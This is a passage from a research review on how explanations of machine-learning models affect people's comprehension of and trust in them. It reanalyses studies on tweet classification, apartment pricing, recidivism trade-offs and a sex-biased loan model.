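If plausible reasons reassure people, reasons that look wrong could make them trust a good model less. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, recruited 327 people online, 286 of whom gave usable answers. Participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then did it again with help from one of three models. The models were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The researchers had trained the last one on reversed labels.

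Some people saw only the model's decision. Others also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the model or words picked at random. The table gives average trust on a five-point scale, with average perceived understanding in brackets.

| Model's accuracy | No highlighting | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 (4.1) | 2.7 (3.9) | 2.7 (3.7) |
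| 76% | 2.6 (3.7) | 2.6 (3.8) | 2.2 (2.9) |
| 3% | 2.0 (2.9) | 1.9 (2.5) | 2.0 (2.5) |

Highlighting words never raised trust. Highlighting even the right words lowered trust in the best model by 0.3, and highlighting random words lowered trust in the middle model by 0.4. With about 32 people per group, differences of up to roughly 0.25 could be due to chance, so the evidence for the second drop is stronger.

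Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people assume a model reasons much as they do. A model that picks up statistical patterns may rely on words that no human would point to, and seeing those words would disappoint people. The researchers didn't ask participants what they had expected, however, so this explanation of the results is untested.

When the best model made a mistake, 36% of people who saw the influential words highlighted changed a correct answer to match it, compared with 17% of those who saw random words highlighted and 6% of those who saw no highlighting. The people who followed the model most were not the ones who reported the most trust in it. The percentages are shaky because the model was right 97% of the time, so it made about one mistake at most in 15 tweets. But the results suggest that an explanation can lower the trust people report while making them more willing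 to follow the model.

In the 2025 loan study, reported trust was instead lowest without an explanation. The difference may be because nearly everyone can tell whether a tweet is offensive, so a few highlighted words add little and may well look wrong to them. Someone with no experience of lending may welcome any reason.

### The model's track record

In Papenmeier and colleagues' study, the model's accuracy affected participants' trust far more than the highlighting did. Without highlighting, average trust was one point (about two standard deviations) higher for the best model than for the worst.

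Accuracy also affected how well people thought they understood the model. In the table, the nine averages for trust have a correlation of .97 with those for perceived understanding, though averages of groups usually correlate much more strongly than individual answers. The worst model always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so it was exactly as predictable. Yet without highlighting, people rated its predictability at 2.1 and the best model's at 3.2. They seem to have felt they understood a model when it agreed with them.

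People can learn a model's track record without knowing anything about how it works. In large randomised experiments, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people's trust in a model depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe (*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*).

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared how explanations and a track record affect trust. Participants made predictions with a model's help, and the researchers varied whether they could see how the model worked and whether they later learned the right answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, reports that seeing how the model worked did not robustly improve trust. Learning the right answer had a significantly larger and more reliable effect.

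This study fairly directly challenges the idea that people need to understand a model to trust it. But it compares two kinds of information rather than two levels of understanding, and people may have learned little from the explanations.

### Explanations that people barely read

Many people may not read an explanation closely enough to learn much from it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or a written description. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students.

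People spent less than five seconds on the final choice in 45% of cases. In the second round of the study, which tested the bar chart and the written description, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

That figure probably exaggerates how little people read. The researchers hid the instruction in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally spent about half as long on a suggestion they agreed with. Their accuracy also rose from 65.5% to 72.3% once they had seen the suggestions, and those who answered within two seconds did at least as well as those who took longer, so they weren't just clicking through.

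Even so, two of the explanations seemed to change people's minds. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with the written description as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. The highlighting contained the same kind of information but had no clear effect, which suggests that format matters. However, the 95% intervals are very wide (2.0 to 21.7 for the description and 1.2 to 20.7 for the chart). The study also tested the description and the chart in a later round than the other two versions, with a different AI, whose suggestions may account for some of the difference.

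Among people with no experience of AI, the written description led 77% to switch when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. They were probably responding more to having an explanation, or to its length and confident tone, than to the information it gave about the student.

### Inflating or hiding an effect of comprehension

Suppose a chart teaches loan officers how a good model works, and understanding the model makes them trust it more. If they also trust the model more just because it comes with a chart, or because the chart gives the reasons a banker would give, understanding will appear to matter more than it does. If the chart's reasons look odd to them, they will trust the model less, which will hide some or all of the effect of understanding.

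Officers should trust a biased model less once they understand it. A reassuring chart would hide this effect, and an odd-looking one would exaggerate it. If a chart left out the information officers would most obviously object to, as the description without race and gender did, their trust could rise instead of falling.

A track record can cause either error. If every officer watches the model get 40 applications right, they may all trust it so much that understanding its explanations adds little. But if some officers work with an accurate model and others with a poor one, the accurate model may raise ratings of both understanding and trust. Differences between systems may have had this effect in Rehman's survey.

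Officers who don't read the chart make the effect of comprehension harder to detect, because they learn nothing from it that could change their trust. They can also push an instrumental-variable estimate further above the true effect, because any trust gained from merely having a chart is then divided by a smaller average gain in comprehension.

Comparing real explanations with placebic ones, which give no reasons, would control for the effect of simply seeing an explanation, provided the placebic text is as long and worded as confidently as the real one. It wouldn't control for the effect of plausibility, because a text without reasons can't match or violate anyone's expectations.

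### Partial comprehension

Some of these effects may involve more understanding than they seem to. An officer who glances at a chart for four seconds can see that the longest bar is for sex. She would get most of a 21-question quiz wrong, but she has learned the most important thing about the model. If she trusts the model less as a result, comprehension caused the drop in trust.

Several of the experiments show signs of this. Spillner and colleagues' participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. They weren't switching at random, so they must have used some information, though it may have come from the student's record rather than the explanation. In the experiment with exam questions, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 6 percentage points with no explanation, and by 21 points with either the full reasoning text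 or arguments for and against. People may have followed enough of the reasoning to notice errors in it.

The law students are a harder case. They read the rules, noticed whether race and gender were there and based their decisions on that, as a careful reader should. Someone who memorised the most misleading description could predict the model's decision for about 98% of similar defendants, and so would do very well on a test of forward simulation, but she would be wrong about which features the model used. Whether she counts as understanding the model depends on whether the researcher tests her predictions or her knowledge of those features.

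Partial comprehension can't explain all of these effects, because the placebic app gave people nothing to learn about its algorithm. But some effects of plausibility or a quick glance may come from partial comprehension, so researchers who remove them all from their estimate may remove some of what they are trying to measure.

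## Experiments that changed how well people understood a model

Several research teams have given groups different explanations, or different help with the same explanation, and then measured comprehension and trust. Comprehension usually rose, but trust only sometimes rose with it. In one experiment, people handed more decisions to the AI without getting any better at predicting what it would do.

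A finding of "no difference in trust" is weak evidence that there is none unless the experiment was large enough to detect one. The pooled correlation of .196 between explainability and trust is a rough guide to the size of difference to expect. In an experiment with two equally sized groups, it corresponds to a gap of about .40 standard deviations between their average trust ratings. Researchers need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and most of these experiments had far fewer.

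### Better comprehension without a clear change in trust

*The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based art recommender* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) studied a website that suggested works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Participants rated artworks and then chose six for a short talk about their own taste. For 19 participants, each suggestion had a "why?" link that listed what the work had in common with others they had liked, such as the artist or theme. The other 22 had no such link.

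People with the link felt they understood the system better (4.9 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale). When interviewed about the system, a typical person with the link got about 95% of their statements right, compared with 71% without it. The researchers scored interviews for only 21 people because scoring took so long. Median trust was 4.7 with the link and 4.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

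The published test result implies that someone with the link would trust the system more than someone without it 57% of the time, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 75%. So the link may have lowered trust somewhat or raised it a great deal. The researchers left out anyone who had the link and never clicked it. They couldn't leave out the people in the other group who wouldn't have clicked it either, so the two groups may have differed in curiosity as well as in what they saw.

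Across all 60 people in the study, including a third group who saw how certain the system was, those who felt they understood it better trusted it more. But among the 21 people with interview scores, the correlation between how well they felt they understood the system and their tested understanding was only .005, so we can infer little about what people actually knew from the link between felt understanding and trust.

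Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested comprehension more thoroughly. Their model sorted master's degree applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. They randomly assigned 199 online workers to five groups. One group saw only a list of the attributes the model considered, and the other four each used a different interface. Two of the interfaces were interactive, so people could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, and two were static, with a fixed set of applicants. One interface of each kind was also "white-box", with a bar showing how the attributes added up to the decision. The "black-box" ones showed only the applicant and the decision.

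In three of the quiz's 12 questions, the researchers hid an attribute's name and asked whether raising its value would help the applicant, so people couldn't answer from what they already believed about universities. The table compares each interface with the plain list, whose users averaged 4.63 correct answers and a trust rating of 4.46 out of 7. The intervals for trust come from the published standard errors.

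| Interface | Extra correct answers | Change in felt understanding (7-point scale) | Change in trust (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, interactive | 2.87 | .69 | .05 (−.46 to .56) |
| Black-box, interactive | 2.31 | .64 | .24 (−.29 to .77) |
| White-box, static | 1.34 | .30 | .24 (−.29 to .77) |
| Black-box, static | .55 | .28 | .02 (−.51 to .55) |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the most effective interface raised quiz scores by about one and a half standard deviations and left trust almost unchanged. They conclude that comprehension did not affect trust. This conclusion is too strong, because with about 40 people per group, the experiment had only around a 40% chance of detecting a difference in trust of 0.40 standard deviations.

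The result does count against a very strong effect. If the white-box interactive interface could change trust only by changing comprehension, then even at the top of the interval, trust rose by .56 points for 2.87 more correct answers, or only about .2 points per answer. Some of the quiz gain may also not be knowledge. Cheng and colleagues describe people using the interfaces to answer the questions, so those with an interactive one could try out a change and read off the result.

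Participants' comments suggest why trust might not have changed. Some disliked the idea of a machine making the final decision about a person's application, an objection that seeing how the machine adds up test scores doesn't address. Others distrusted the model because the attribute names were hidden. The names were hidden from all five groups, so this can't have created a difference between them, but it may have limited how much trust could rise.

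Technical experience is a good example of a confounder in these data. People with more of it trusted the model more and felt they understood it better, but they did no better on the quiz.

### Easier to predict, but no more persuasive

The most informative null result on reliance comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw how much each feature added to the price or saw nothing about how the model worked. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

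Before seeing each of the model's predictions, people guessed what it would be. Those with the visible two-feature model guessed much more accurately than the other groups. The published statistics imply an improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, and slightly more in the second, which had 750 and used lower prices.

Participants then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. In both experiments, people stayed no closer to the visible two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to. The researchers had sized the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Together, the two results make a difference of more than about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction unlikely. Unlike Cramer's and Cheng's teams,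 these researchers could have detected a fairly small effect.

Someone's estimate may be close to the model's prediction because she already had the same price in mind, so a third experiment asked 1,000 people for an estimate before and after they saw the prediction. If someone first estimates $800,000, the model predicts $1,000,000 and she changes her estimate to $900,000, she has moved half of the way to the prediction, and her "weight of advice" is 0.5. This measure didn't differ meaningfully between the two groups either.

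For most of these apartments, it would have been sensible to follow the model more, since its predictions were better than people's own estimates. But this would have been a mistake for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the model added $350,000 per bathroom and its prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they pointed out unusual apartments to some participants, and the difference nearly disappeared.

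One later analysis fits the idea that comprehension increases reliance. People who saw all eight features and their weights were worst at guessing the model's predictions and followed them least. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and a confusing screen could have caused both the poor guesses and the low reliance.

### Experiments in which both rose

Some models output a confidence score with each prediction. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of these scores in two experiments with 90 people each, reported in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*. One model predicted whether a person earned less than $50,000, and the other whether an employee would leave a company. A third of the participants saw a table of changes to the person's details that would alter the model's confidence.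 Another third saw a graph of the same kind of information, and the rest saw no explanation.

To test comprehension, the researchers showed participants the details of three people and asked which prediction the model would be most confident about. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. Participants then rated eight statements about their trust. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen participant with the explanation would score higher than one without it, so 50% means no difference.

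| Explanation | Higher comprehension score | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Income, table | 71% | 61% |
| Income, graph | 81% | 76% |
| Leaving the company, table | 93% | 67% |
| Leaving the company, graph | 94% | 72% |

Le and colleagues report that all four increases in trust were significant (*p* < .001). For the income table, that can't be right if the analysis used one trust score per person, because an effect of the published size between two groups of 30 would have a *p*-value of about .16. The published value would make sense if the analysis had treated each person's eight ratings as coming from eight people. The other three increases are still significant when recalculated for 30 people per group, with *p*-values of about .02 or less.

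It's less clear that comprehension caused the differences in trust. Only the groups with explanations saw the model's confidence scores, and they saw the reasons for those scores at the same time. A model that reports its own confidence may seem more careful, even to people who don't follow the reasons. These groups also rated their satisfaction with the explanations just before rating their trust, and people who had just rated an explanation highly may have rated their trust highly to be consistent.

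Comprehension rose far more in the experiment about employees than in the one about income, yet the average increase in trust was about the same. This is only weak evidence against comprehension as the main cause, because the two experiments used different models and different people.

In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that pooled studies of AI assistants) came closer to changing comprehension while keeping the explanation the same. Sixty students and university staff each saw one of four types of feature attribution, including LIME and SHAP, for models that identify objects in photos. A third of them could then question EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained to discuss explanations. Another third talked to LLaVA-1.5, the general-purpose model EMCEE was built from, and the rest reread the material for 15 minutes.

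The comprehension test asked people to pick the most accurate of three models using only explanations of their decisions. Everyone took the test and rated their trust before and after the session. These are the average changes across the four types of explanation.

| Group (20 people each) | Picked the best model | Felt understanding (7-point scale) | Trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the material | +2 percentage points | −.05 | +.03 |
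| Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | +8 points | +.80 | +.30 |
| Talked to EMCEE | +21 points | +1.30 | +.88 |

This experiment is better than most because it includes the LLaVA-1.5 group. Both chatbot groups had a pleasant chat, which may itself raise trust, but the group that learned more also gained more trust. However, EMCEE's answers were easier to follow and more often correct, so they may have raised trust by making a better impression as well as by teaching people more.

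The main limitation is that the ratings measured trust in the explanation method, not trust in the model it explained. Someone who learns how LIME works might trust LIME more but trust the model less because of what LIME shows about it. For the comprehension test, Zhang and colleagues chose photos for which the more accurate models had more reasonable-looking explanations, so a person could do well by picking the explanation that looked most sensible. The degrees of freedom reported for the trust result also don't fit an experiment with 60 people in three groups, so the *p*-value is hard to interpret.

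### More delegation without better predictions

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of an AI that estimated Dutch house prices. They randomly assigned 236 online workers to see no explanation, SHAP scores, an ordinary counterfactual explanation or an "interval" counterfactual. With made-up figures, for example, an ordinary counterfactual might be that the AI would have valued the house at €50,000 less if its living area had been 90 square metres, while an interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 85 to 95 square metres. Each person saw only one type of explanation, although the abstract calls the design "within-subjects".

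Everyone went through the same three stages:

| Stage | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 houses) | The house's details, the AI's estimate and any explanation | Estimated the true price |
| 2 (20 houses) | The house's details only | Estimated the true price and predicted the AI's estimate |
| 3 (30 houses) | The house's details, with three of the ten hidden half of the time | Chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price |

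In the first stage, people given interval counterfactuals made errors 0.164 standard deviations smaller than those of people given no explanation. Röber and colleagues interpret this as better understanding of the model. In the second stage, which properly tested forward simulation, no group predicted the AI significantly better than any other.

In the third stage, the interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all the details of the house. The coefficient of 3.99 means a person's odds of choosing the AI were about 54 times as high. The effect is less dramatic than this suggests, because the statistical model estimates the change for an individual and can give enormous odds ratios when many people nearly always make the same choice. When some details were missing, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and the explanations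 made no significant difference.

The choice had modest stakes, since more accurate prices gave people a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. They chose before seeing the AI's estimate for that house.

The first stage doesn't isolate comprehension, because participants could see the AI's estimate. Suppose a house is worth €300,000, the AI's estimate is €310,000, and a participant's own guess is €380,000. If she answers halfway between the two, at €345,000, she is wrong by €45,000. If an explanation makes her trust the AI more, she might move 80% of the way to its estimate, answer €324,000 and be wrong by €24,000. Her error has nearly halved, although she has learned nothing about how the AI works.

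More generally, if *m* is the AI's estimate, *u* is her own and *w* is the weight she gives to the AI's, her answer is *wm* + (1 − *w*)*u*. When the AI is more accurate than she is, raising *w* usually reduces her error. In this study, people's errors tended to be larger when they relied on themselves, so the first and third stages may both have measured willingness to rely on the AI.

The second stage supports this reading. The groups didn't differ significantly in either of the estimates they made there, when they could no longer see the AI's estimate. If interval counterfactuals had taught people how the AI values houses, or even how the housing market does, some of that knowledge should have lasted.

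With about 59 people per group, the second stage could still have missed a modest gain in comprehension. The published results for the first stage imply a margin of error of about .14 standard deviations, nearly as large as the effect found there, and the second stage may have been about as precise.

The experiment also doesn't establish that intervals work better than other explanations, because the three types of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another in the first stage. Ordinary counterfactuals reduced errors by .123 standard deviations in that stage, and SHAP scores reduced them by .097. Neither result differed significantly from no explanation.

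### Experiments on the feeling of understanding

Some researchers have tried to change how well people feel they understand an AI. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge argue that patients resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box and partly because they wrongly believe they understand how human doctors decide. The paper reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people in total.

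In one comparison, a brief explanation of how the provider makes decisions raised people's sense that they understood the AI from 4.20 to 5.71 on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to use it from 4.61 to 5.31. The explanation also nearly eliminated their preference for a human doctor, which was .57 points without it. Because the researchers assigned the explanation at random, this is good evidence that it made people more willing to use the AI. It is weaker evidence that feeling they understood the AI was the reason, since even Eiband's placebic messages, which explained nothing, raised ratings of this kind.

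*The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Gong, Tang and Peng, 2024) applied the same idea to robots that prepare drugs for infusion in hospitals. In the third study, 130 people imagined needing an infusion. Half read that pharmacists would prepare it, and half read that robots would.

| | Pharmacists | Robots | Difference in standard deviations |
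|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 4.78 | .81 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 5.24 | 4.41 | .72 |
| Correct quiz answers (of 3) | 1.14 | .95 | .26 (not significant) |

Gong and colleagues conclude that how well people felt they understood explains the difference in trust, and that their quiz scores don't. But both groups averaged almost exactly one correct answer, which is what they would have got by guessing, since each question had three options. The questions were about details few patients would know, such as how much of the drug is left over. Since the scores were mostly luck, they couldn't have explained the difference in trust, and we can't learn from the study whether real comprehension matters.

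The felt-understanding result has a different problem. The researchers randomised who would prepare the drugs, not how well people felt they understood the process.

Their fourth study did change felt understanding. The researchers asked 130 people to describe in detail how pharmacists or robots prepare an infusion. Felt understanding of the pharmacists then fell from 5.65 to 4.51, while for the robots it stayed at about 3.3. The study didn't measure trust, so we don't know whether people trusted pharmacists less once they realised they understood them less well than they had thought.

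The fifth study randomly gave some of its 200 participants a consent form describing how the infusion would be prepared. The form raised felt understanding of the robots from 3.72 to 5.19. Gong and colleagues say the form thereby increased trust, but they don't report average trust in the robots with and without it. They infer the increase from a mediation analysis, which has the same weakness as the one by Truss and colleagues. Comparing the two groups' trust directly would have been simpler and more convincing.

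### Why counting the results is misleading

About half of these experiments reported a rise in trust and the rest did not, but their estimates conflict less than that split suggests. The table puts the main trust results on a common scale, calculated from the published statistics. The last column gives each comparison's chance of detecting a true change of .40.

| Comparison | Change in trust, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Chance of detecting .40 |
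|---|---|---|
| Cramer: "why?" link | .25 (−.4 to .9) | about 25% |
| Cheng: white-box, interactive | .04 (−.4 to .5) | about 40% |
| Cheng: black-box, interactive | .20 (−.2 to .6) | about 40% |
| Le: income, table | .38 (−.1 to .9) | about 33% |
| Le: income, graph | .98 (.4 to 1.5) | about 33% |
| Le: leaving the company, table | .62 (.1 to 1.1) | about 33% |
| Le: leaving the company, graph | .80 (.3 to 1.3) | about 33% |
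| Poursabzi-Sangdeh: confidence in the model, first experiment | .23 (.12 to .34) | over 99% |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh: confidence in the model, second experiment | .07 (−.06 to .20) | over 99% |

Even if every explanation in the small experiments had raised trust by .40, most of the comparisons would still not have been statistically significant. Someone counting the significant results would wrongly conclude that explanations usually fail to raise trust.

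The small experiments can also overstate an effect. With 30 people per group, a difference has to reach about .5 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant result will look large even if the true effect is small. If researchers are more likely to publish significant results, the published average will be too high.

The last two rows of the table come from nearly identical experiments in which people rated how confident they were that the model's prediction was right. Confidence was significantly higher with the visible two-feature model in the first experiment but not in the second, although the two estimates differ by no more than chance could plausibly explain. Combined, they suggest a small but probably real rise in confidence of about .17 standard deviations, though people didn't follow the model more closely.

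Counting also lumps together different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues measured trust in explanation methods, Cadario and colleagues measured willingness to use an AI, and Röber and colleagues measured delegation. An explanation could easily change one of these without changing the others.

The best-supported pattern is that explanations can greatly improve comprehension while changing trust in the model little. Cheng's best interface and the visible two-feature model both had large effects on comprehension but at most modest effects on trust or reliance. The larger increases in trust come from small experiments in which people also got confidence scores or a helpful conversation. Most of these results are consistent with comprehension having a small positive effect on trust or none at all, but not with a strong effect that holds everywhere.

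These results mostly come from models that were reasonably accurate and had no obvious bias, so understanding the models better gave people little reason to change their minds about them. In the loan experiments by Kaufman and colleagues, people who came to understand a biased model trusted it less. That result would be classed as a failure if only increases in trust counted as successes.

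## When understanding lowers trust: explanations of a biased loan model

When a loan officer comes to understand a model, what she learns may be good news or bad news. Her trust should rise or fall depending on how the model compares with what she expected. Suppose she would rate her trust at *m* before understanding anything about the model and at *q* if she understood it completely. If *c* is how much of it she understands, from 0 to 1, a simple formula for her trust is

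*m* + *c*(*q* − *m*)

An officer who expects a decent model might start at 4.5 out of 7. If learning everything about how it treats women would bring her down to 3.0, learning half of that brings her down to 3.75. A colleague who expected blatant discrimination and started at 2.0 would go up to 2.5 after learning the same amount. If the model is about as good as people expected, *q* − *m* is close to zero and comprehension makes little difference.

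### A model that recognises snow

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how learning about a model's flaw affects trust, using a model they had made flawed on purpose. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The model learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the model called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

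The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, while the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3.

The rise in comprehension is too large to be chance, but the fall in trust is less certain. Its *p*-value is .016 if the three students who trusted the model at the end had trusted it all along, and .09 if all three had not trusted it at first. The study also had no group that saw the photos twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or become suspicious because the researchers asked them again how the model worked.

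In another of the team's experiments, online workers compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with a version trained on messages from which the researchers had removed many misleading features. The first classified 94.0% of the original test messages correctly, but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages. The cleaned version scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers who saw explanations of both models' decisions were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, although its original test score was lower. They had to choose one of the two, so the experiment doesn't show how much they trusted either.

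### Opposite reactions to the same information

People can also learn the same facts about a model and disagree about whether they are good news. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built displays for exploring models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A strict model leads courts to detain more people who would not have reoffended, and a lenient one leads them to release more people who will. Making the errors more equal between Black and White defendants also increases the total number of errors. In one set of models, reducing the gap between the two groups from 158 errors to 21 raised the total from 1,253 to 1,651.

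The analysis covers 286 online workers, of whom 179 used one of two displays and 107 used none. People without a display answered 36.7% of the questions about these trade-offs correctly, compared with 55.8% for those with a graphical display and 65.6% for those with a text display. Everyone rated their trust in the predictions before and after. Nearly half of the people with a display changed their ratings, with 22.3% trusting the predictions more afterwards and 25.1% trusting them less. Comparing only the averages could easily have hidden these opposing changes.

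In the group without a display, 30% also changed their ratings after answering the questions. If the same share of the people who saw a display would have done so anyway, the displays account for 17 of the 47 percentage points.

Some participants' comments suggest that they started with different expectations. One trusted the model more because an accuracy of around 70% seemed "fairly good", while another lost trust because of the "large error rate". A third objected that researchers could adjust the settings to produce almost any result they wanted. In the formula above, these people would differ in *m*, *q* or both, even if they had learned equally well from the display.

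### Eleven surveys about one lender

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* examines a model with a much clearer flaw. Kaufman, Endres, Xiong Bearfield and Brun trained it on US census data to recommend loans based on predicted income. Men in the data were almost three times as likely as women to receive a loan. In a test set, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women, which made men about 17 times as likely to be approved. It also approved 27% of people over 37, compared with 5.4% of younger people.

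The researchers ran 11 online surveys with about 75 people in each and kept 818 people's answers. Every survey used the same seven scenarios: three about men, three about women, and one about a man and a woman whose details were identical except for sex. The original model approved one of the pair and refused the other, so anyone who looked closely could easily spot its bias.

After each scenario, participants took the three-question comprehension quiz and answered five questions about trust. They said whether they trusted the model to decide on a loan for themselves and for other people, whether they trusted its training data, whether they thought it was accurate, and whether computer models can be trusted to make human decisions. Four more questions, answered yes or no, measured *bias perception*, which is how far a person believes the model treats groups unfairly. Participants said whether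 the model included potentially discriminating factors, used all the features it should, avoided unnecessary ones, and was fair.

Six of the surveys, with 438 people in total, compared charts from existing explanation tools. The other five, with 380 people, used charts that the researchers had designed or altered.

### Lower trust among people who understood more

In the first six surveys, people with higher comprehension scores trusted the model less. The correlation was −.28, with a 95% interval of about −.36 to −.19, so comprehension accounts for about 8% of the variation in trust.

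Kaufman and colleagues then fitted a mediation model in which comprehension affects bias perception, which in turn affects trust. The coefficients are in points on each score.

| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Comprehension → bias perception | .27 |
| Bias perception → trust | −2.35 |
| Comprehension → trust, through bias perception | −.63 |
| Comprehension → trust, by any other route | .05 (not significant) |

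According to this model, someone who scores 10 points higher on comprehension will score 2.7 points higher on bias perception and therefore 6.3 points lower on trust, which averaged about 52. Bias perception seems to explain all of the negative correlation between comprehension and trust. As in other mediation analyses, this result is causal only if no unmeasured factor affects more than one of the three scores.

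The scores for bias perception and trust may also partly measure the same thing. The published regression results imply a correlation of about −.8 between them, which is very strong for two different attitudes. Two of the four questions about bias aren't really about bias. A participant who thinks a bank should look at credit history would say that the model doesn't use all the features it should, which would raise her bias-perception score. Saying that a model is unfair is also close to saying you don't trust it. If both scores largely reflect a general opinion of the model, bias perception will seem to explain the whole effect of comprehension on trust, even if some people lost trust for other reasons.

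The data do provide some evidence about the order of events. If people who understood the model first lost trust in it and began to see bias because of that, holding trust constant should remove the correlation between comprehension and perceived bias. The published figures imply that it removes only about half, although an imprecise measure of trust would also leave some of the correlation.

A bigger problem is that people who saw the same chart differed in how well they understood it, and these differences account for roughly two-thirds of the negative relationship between comprehension and trust. Differences between the charts account for the rest. Someone who reads carefully is likely to do well on the quiz and to notice that the model treats the matched man and woman differently, even if the chart teaches them nothing. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, but attention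 will still have varied among the others.

### Getting the loan

Trust was more strongly related to whether participants liked the model's decisions than to how well they understood them. Participants thought the model would give them a loan in about 52% of cases, and in another 34% they thought it would rightly refuse them. Average trust was 3.72 points higher when they expected a loan than when they didn't, and 1.54 points higher when they thought a refusal would be correct than when they didn't.

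Kaufman and colleagues group both cases under the term "behavioural alignment". People whose views or interests matched the model's decisions trusted it 1.26 standard deviations more and perceived 0.98 standard deviations less bias. Both differences were much larger than any the team produced by changing a chart.

However, the study did not randomise who would benefit from the model. Part of the result is also circular, because a participant who already trusts the model is more likely to think it would be right to refuse her. The result for people who expected a loan is harder to dismiss this way. It suggests that a man could understand that the model favours men and still trust it with his own application.

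Self-interest isn't the only reason people respond differently to bias. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two automated investors. One had earned fair returns for men and women, and the other had earned higher returns but favoured one sex. Women valued fairness more than men did, whether the bias hurt women or men. According to Kaufman's summary of the project, which had more than 1,500 participants, telling people outright that a model was biased had a bigger impact than showing them its biased past performance. Perhaps many of them didn't notice the bias in the performance figures.

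### Three experiments

Kaufman's team ran three experiments to find out whether the correlations were causal.

In the *explicit-values experiment*, everyone saw Ceteris-Paribus profiles of the biased model. With these profiles, people normally have to work out how much each feature mattered. In the altered version, they could move the mouse over a graph and read the amount, for example that an age of 55 had added 0.07.

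The *fair-model experiment* used a new chart that combined the parts of existing charts that seemed to help people most. One group saw this chart for the biased model, and the other saw it for a model trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at nearly equal rates. The second model was slightly less accurate, at 79.0% compared with 81.4% for the biased one.

In the *hidden-bias experiment*, both groups saw the biased model. One group's chart had extra Ceteris-Paribus graphs, because people in the earlier surveys had perceived less bias when they saw such graphs. The other group saw a simpler chart without axes, which the researchers expected to make the bias more noticeable.

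The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Comprehension | Bias perception | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values, compared with ordinary profiles | +.68 | +.22 | −.26 |
| Fair model, compared with biased model | −.16 | −.33 | +.44 |
| Chart that hides bias, compared with simpler chart | −.07 | −.27 | +.20 |

In every row, trust and bias perception moved in opposite directions. The explicit-values result is also about the size expected from the surveys. If the correlation of −.28 were entirely causal, raising comprehension by .68 standard deviations would lower trust by .68 × .28, or .19. The actual fall was .26.

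### Whether comprehension was the cause

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that the relationship is causal, but the experiments support part of this conclusion better than the rest. People plausibly trust a model less when they think it is biased, and the fair-model experiment shows that trust can respond to how biased a model actually is. The claim that better comprehension lowered trust has weaker support because it depends mainly on the explicit-values experiment, the only one that changed comprehension substantially.

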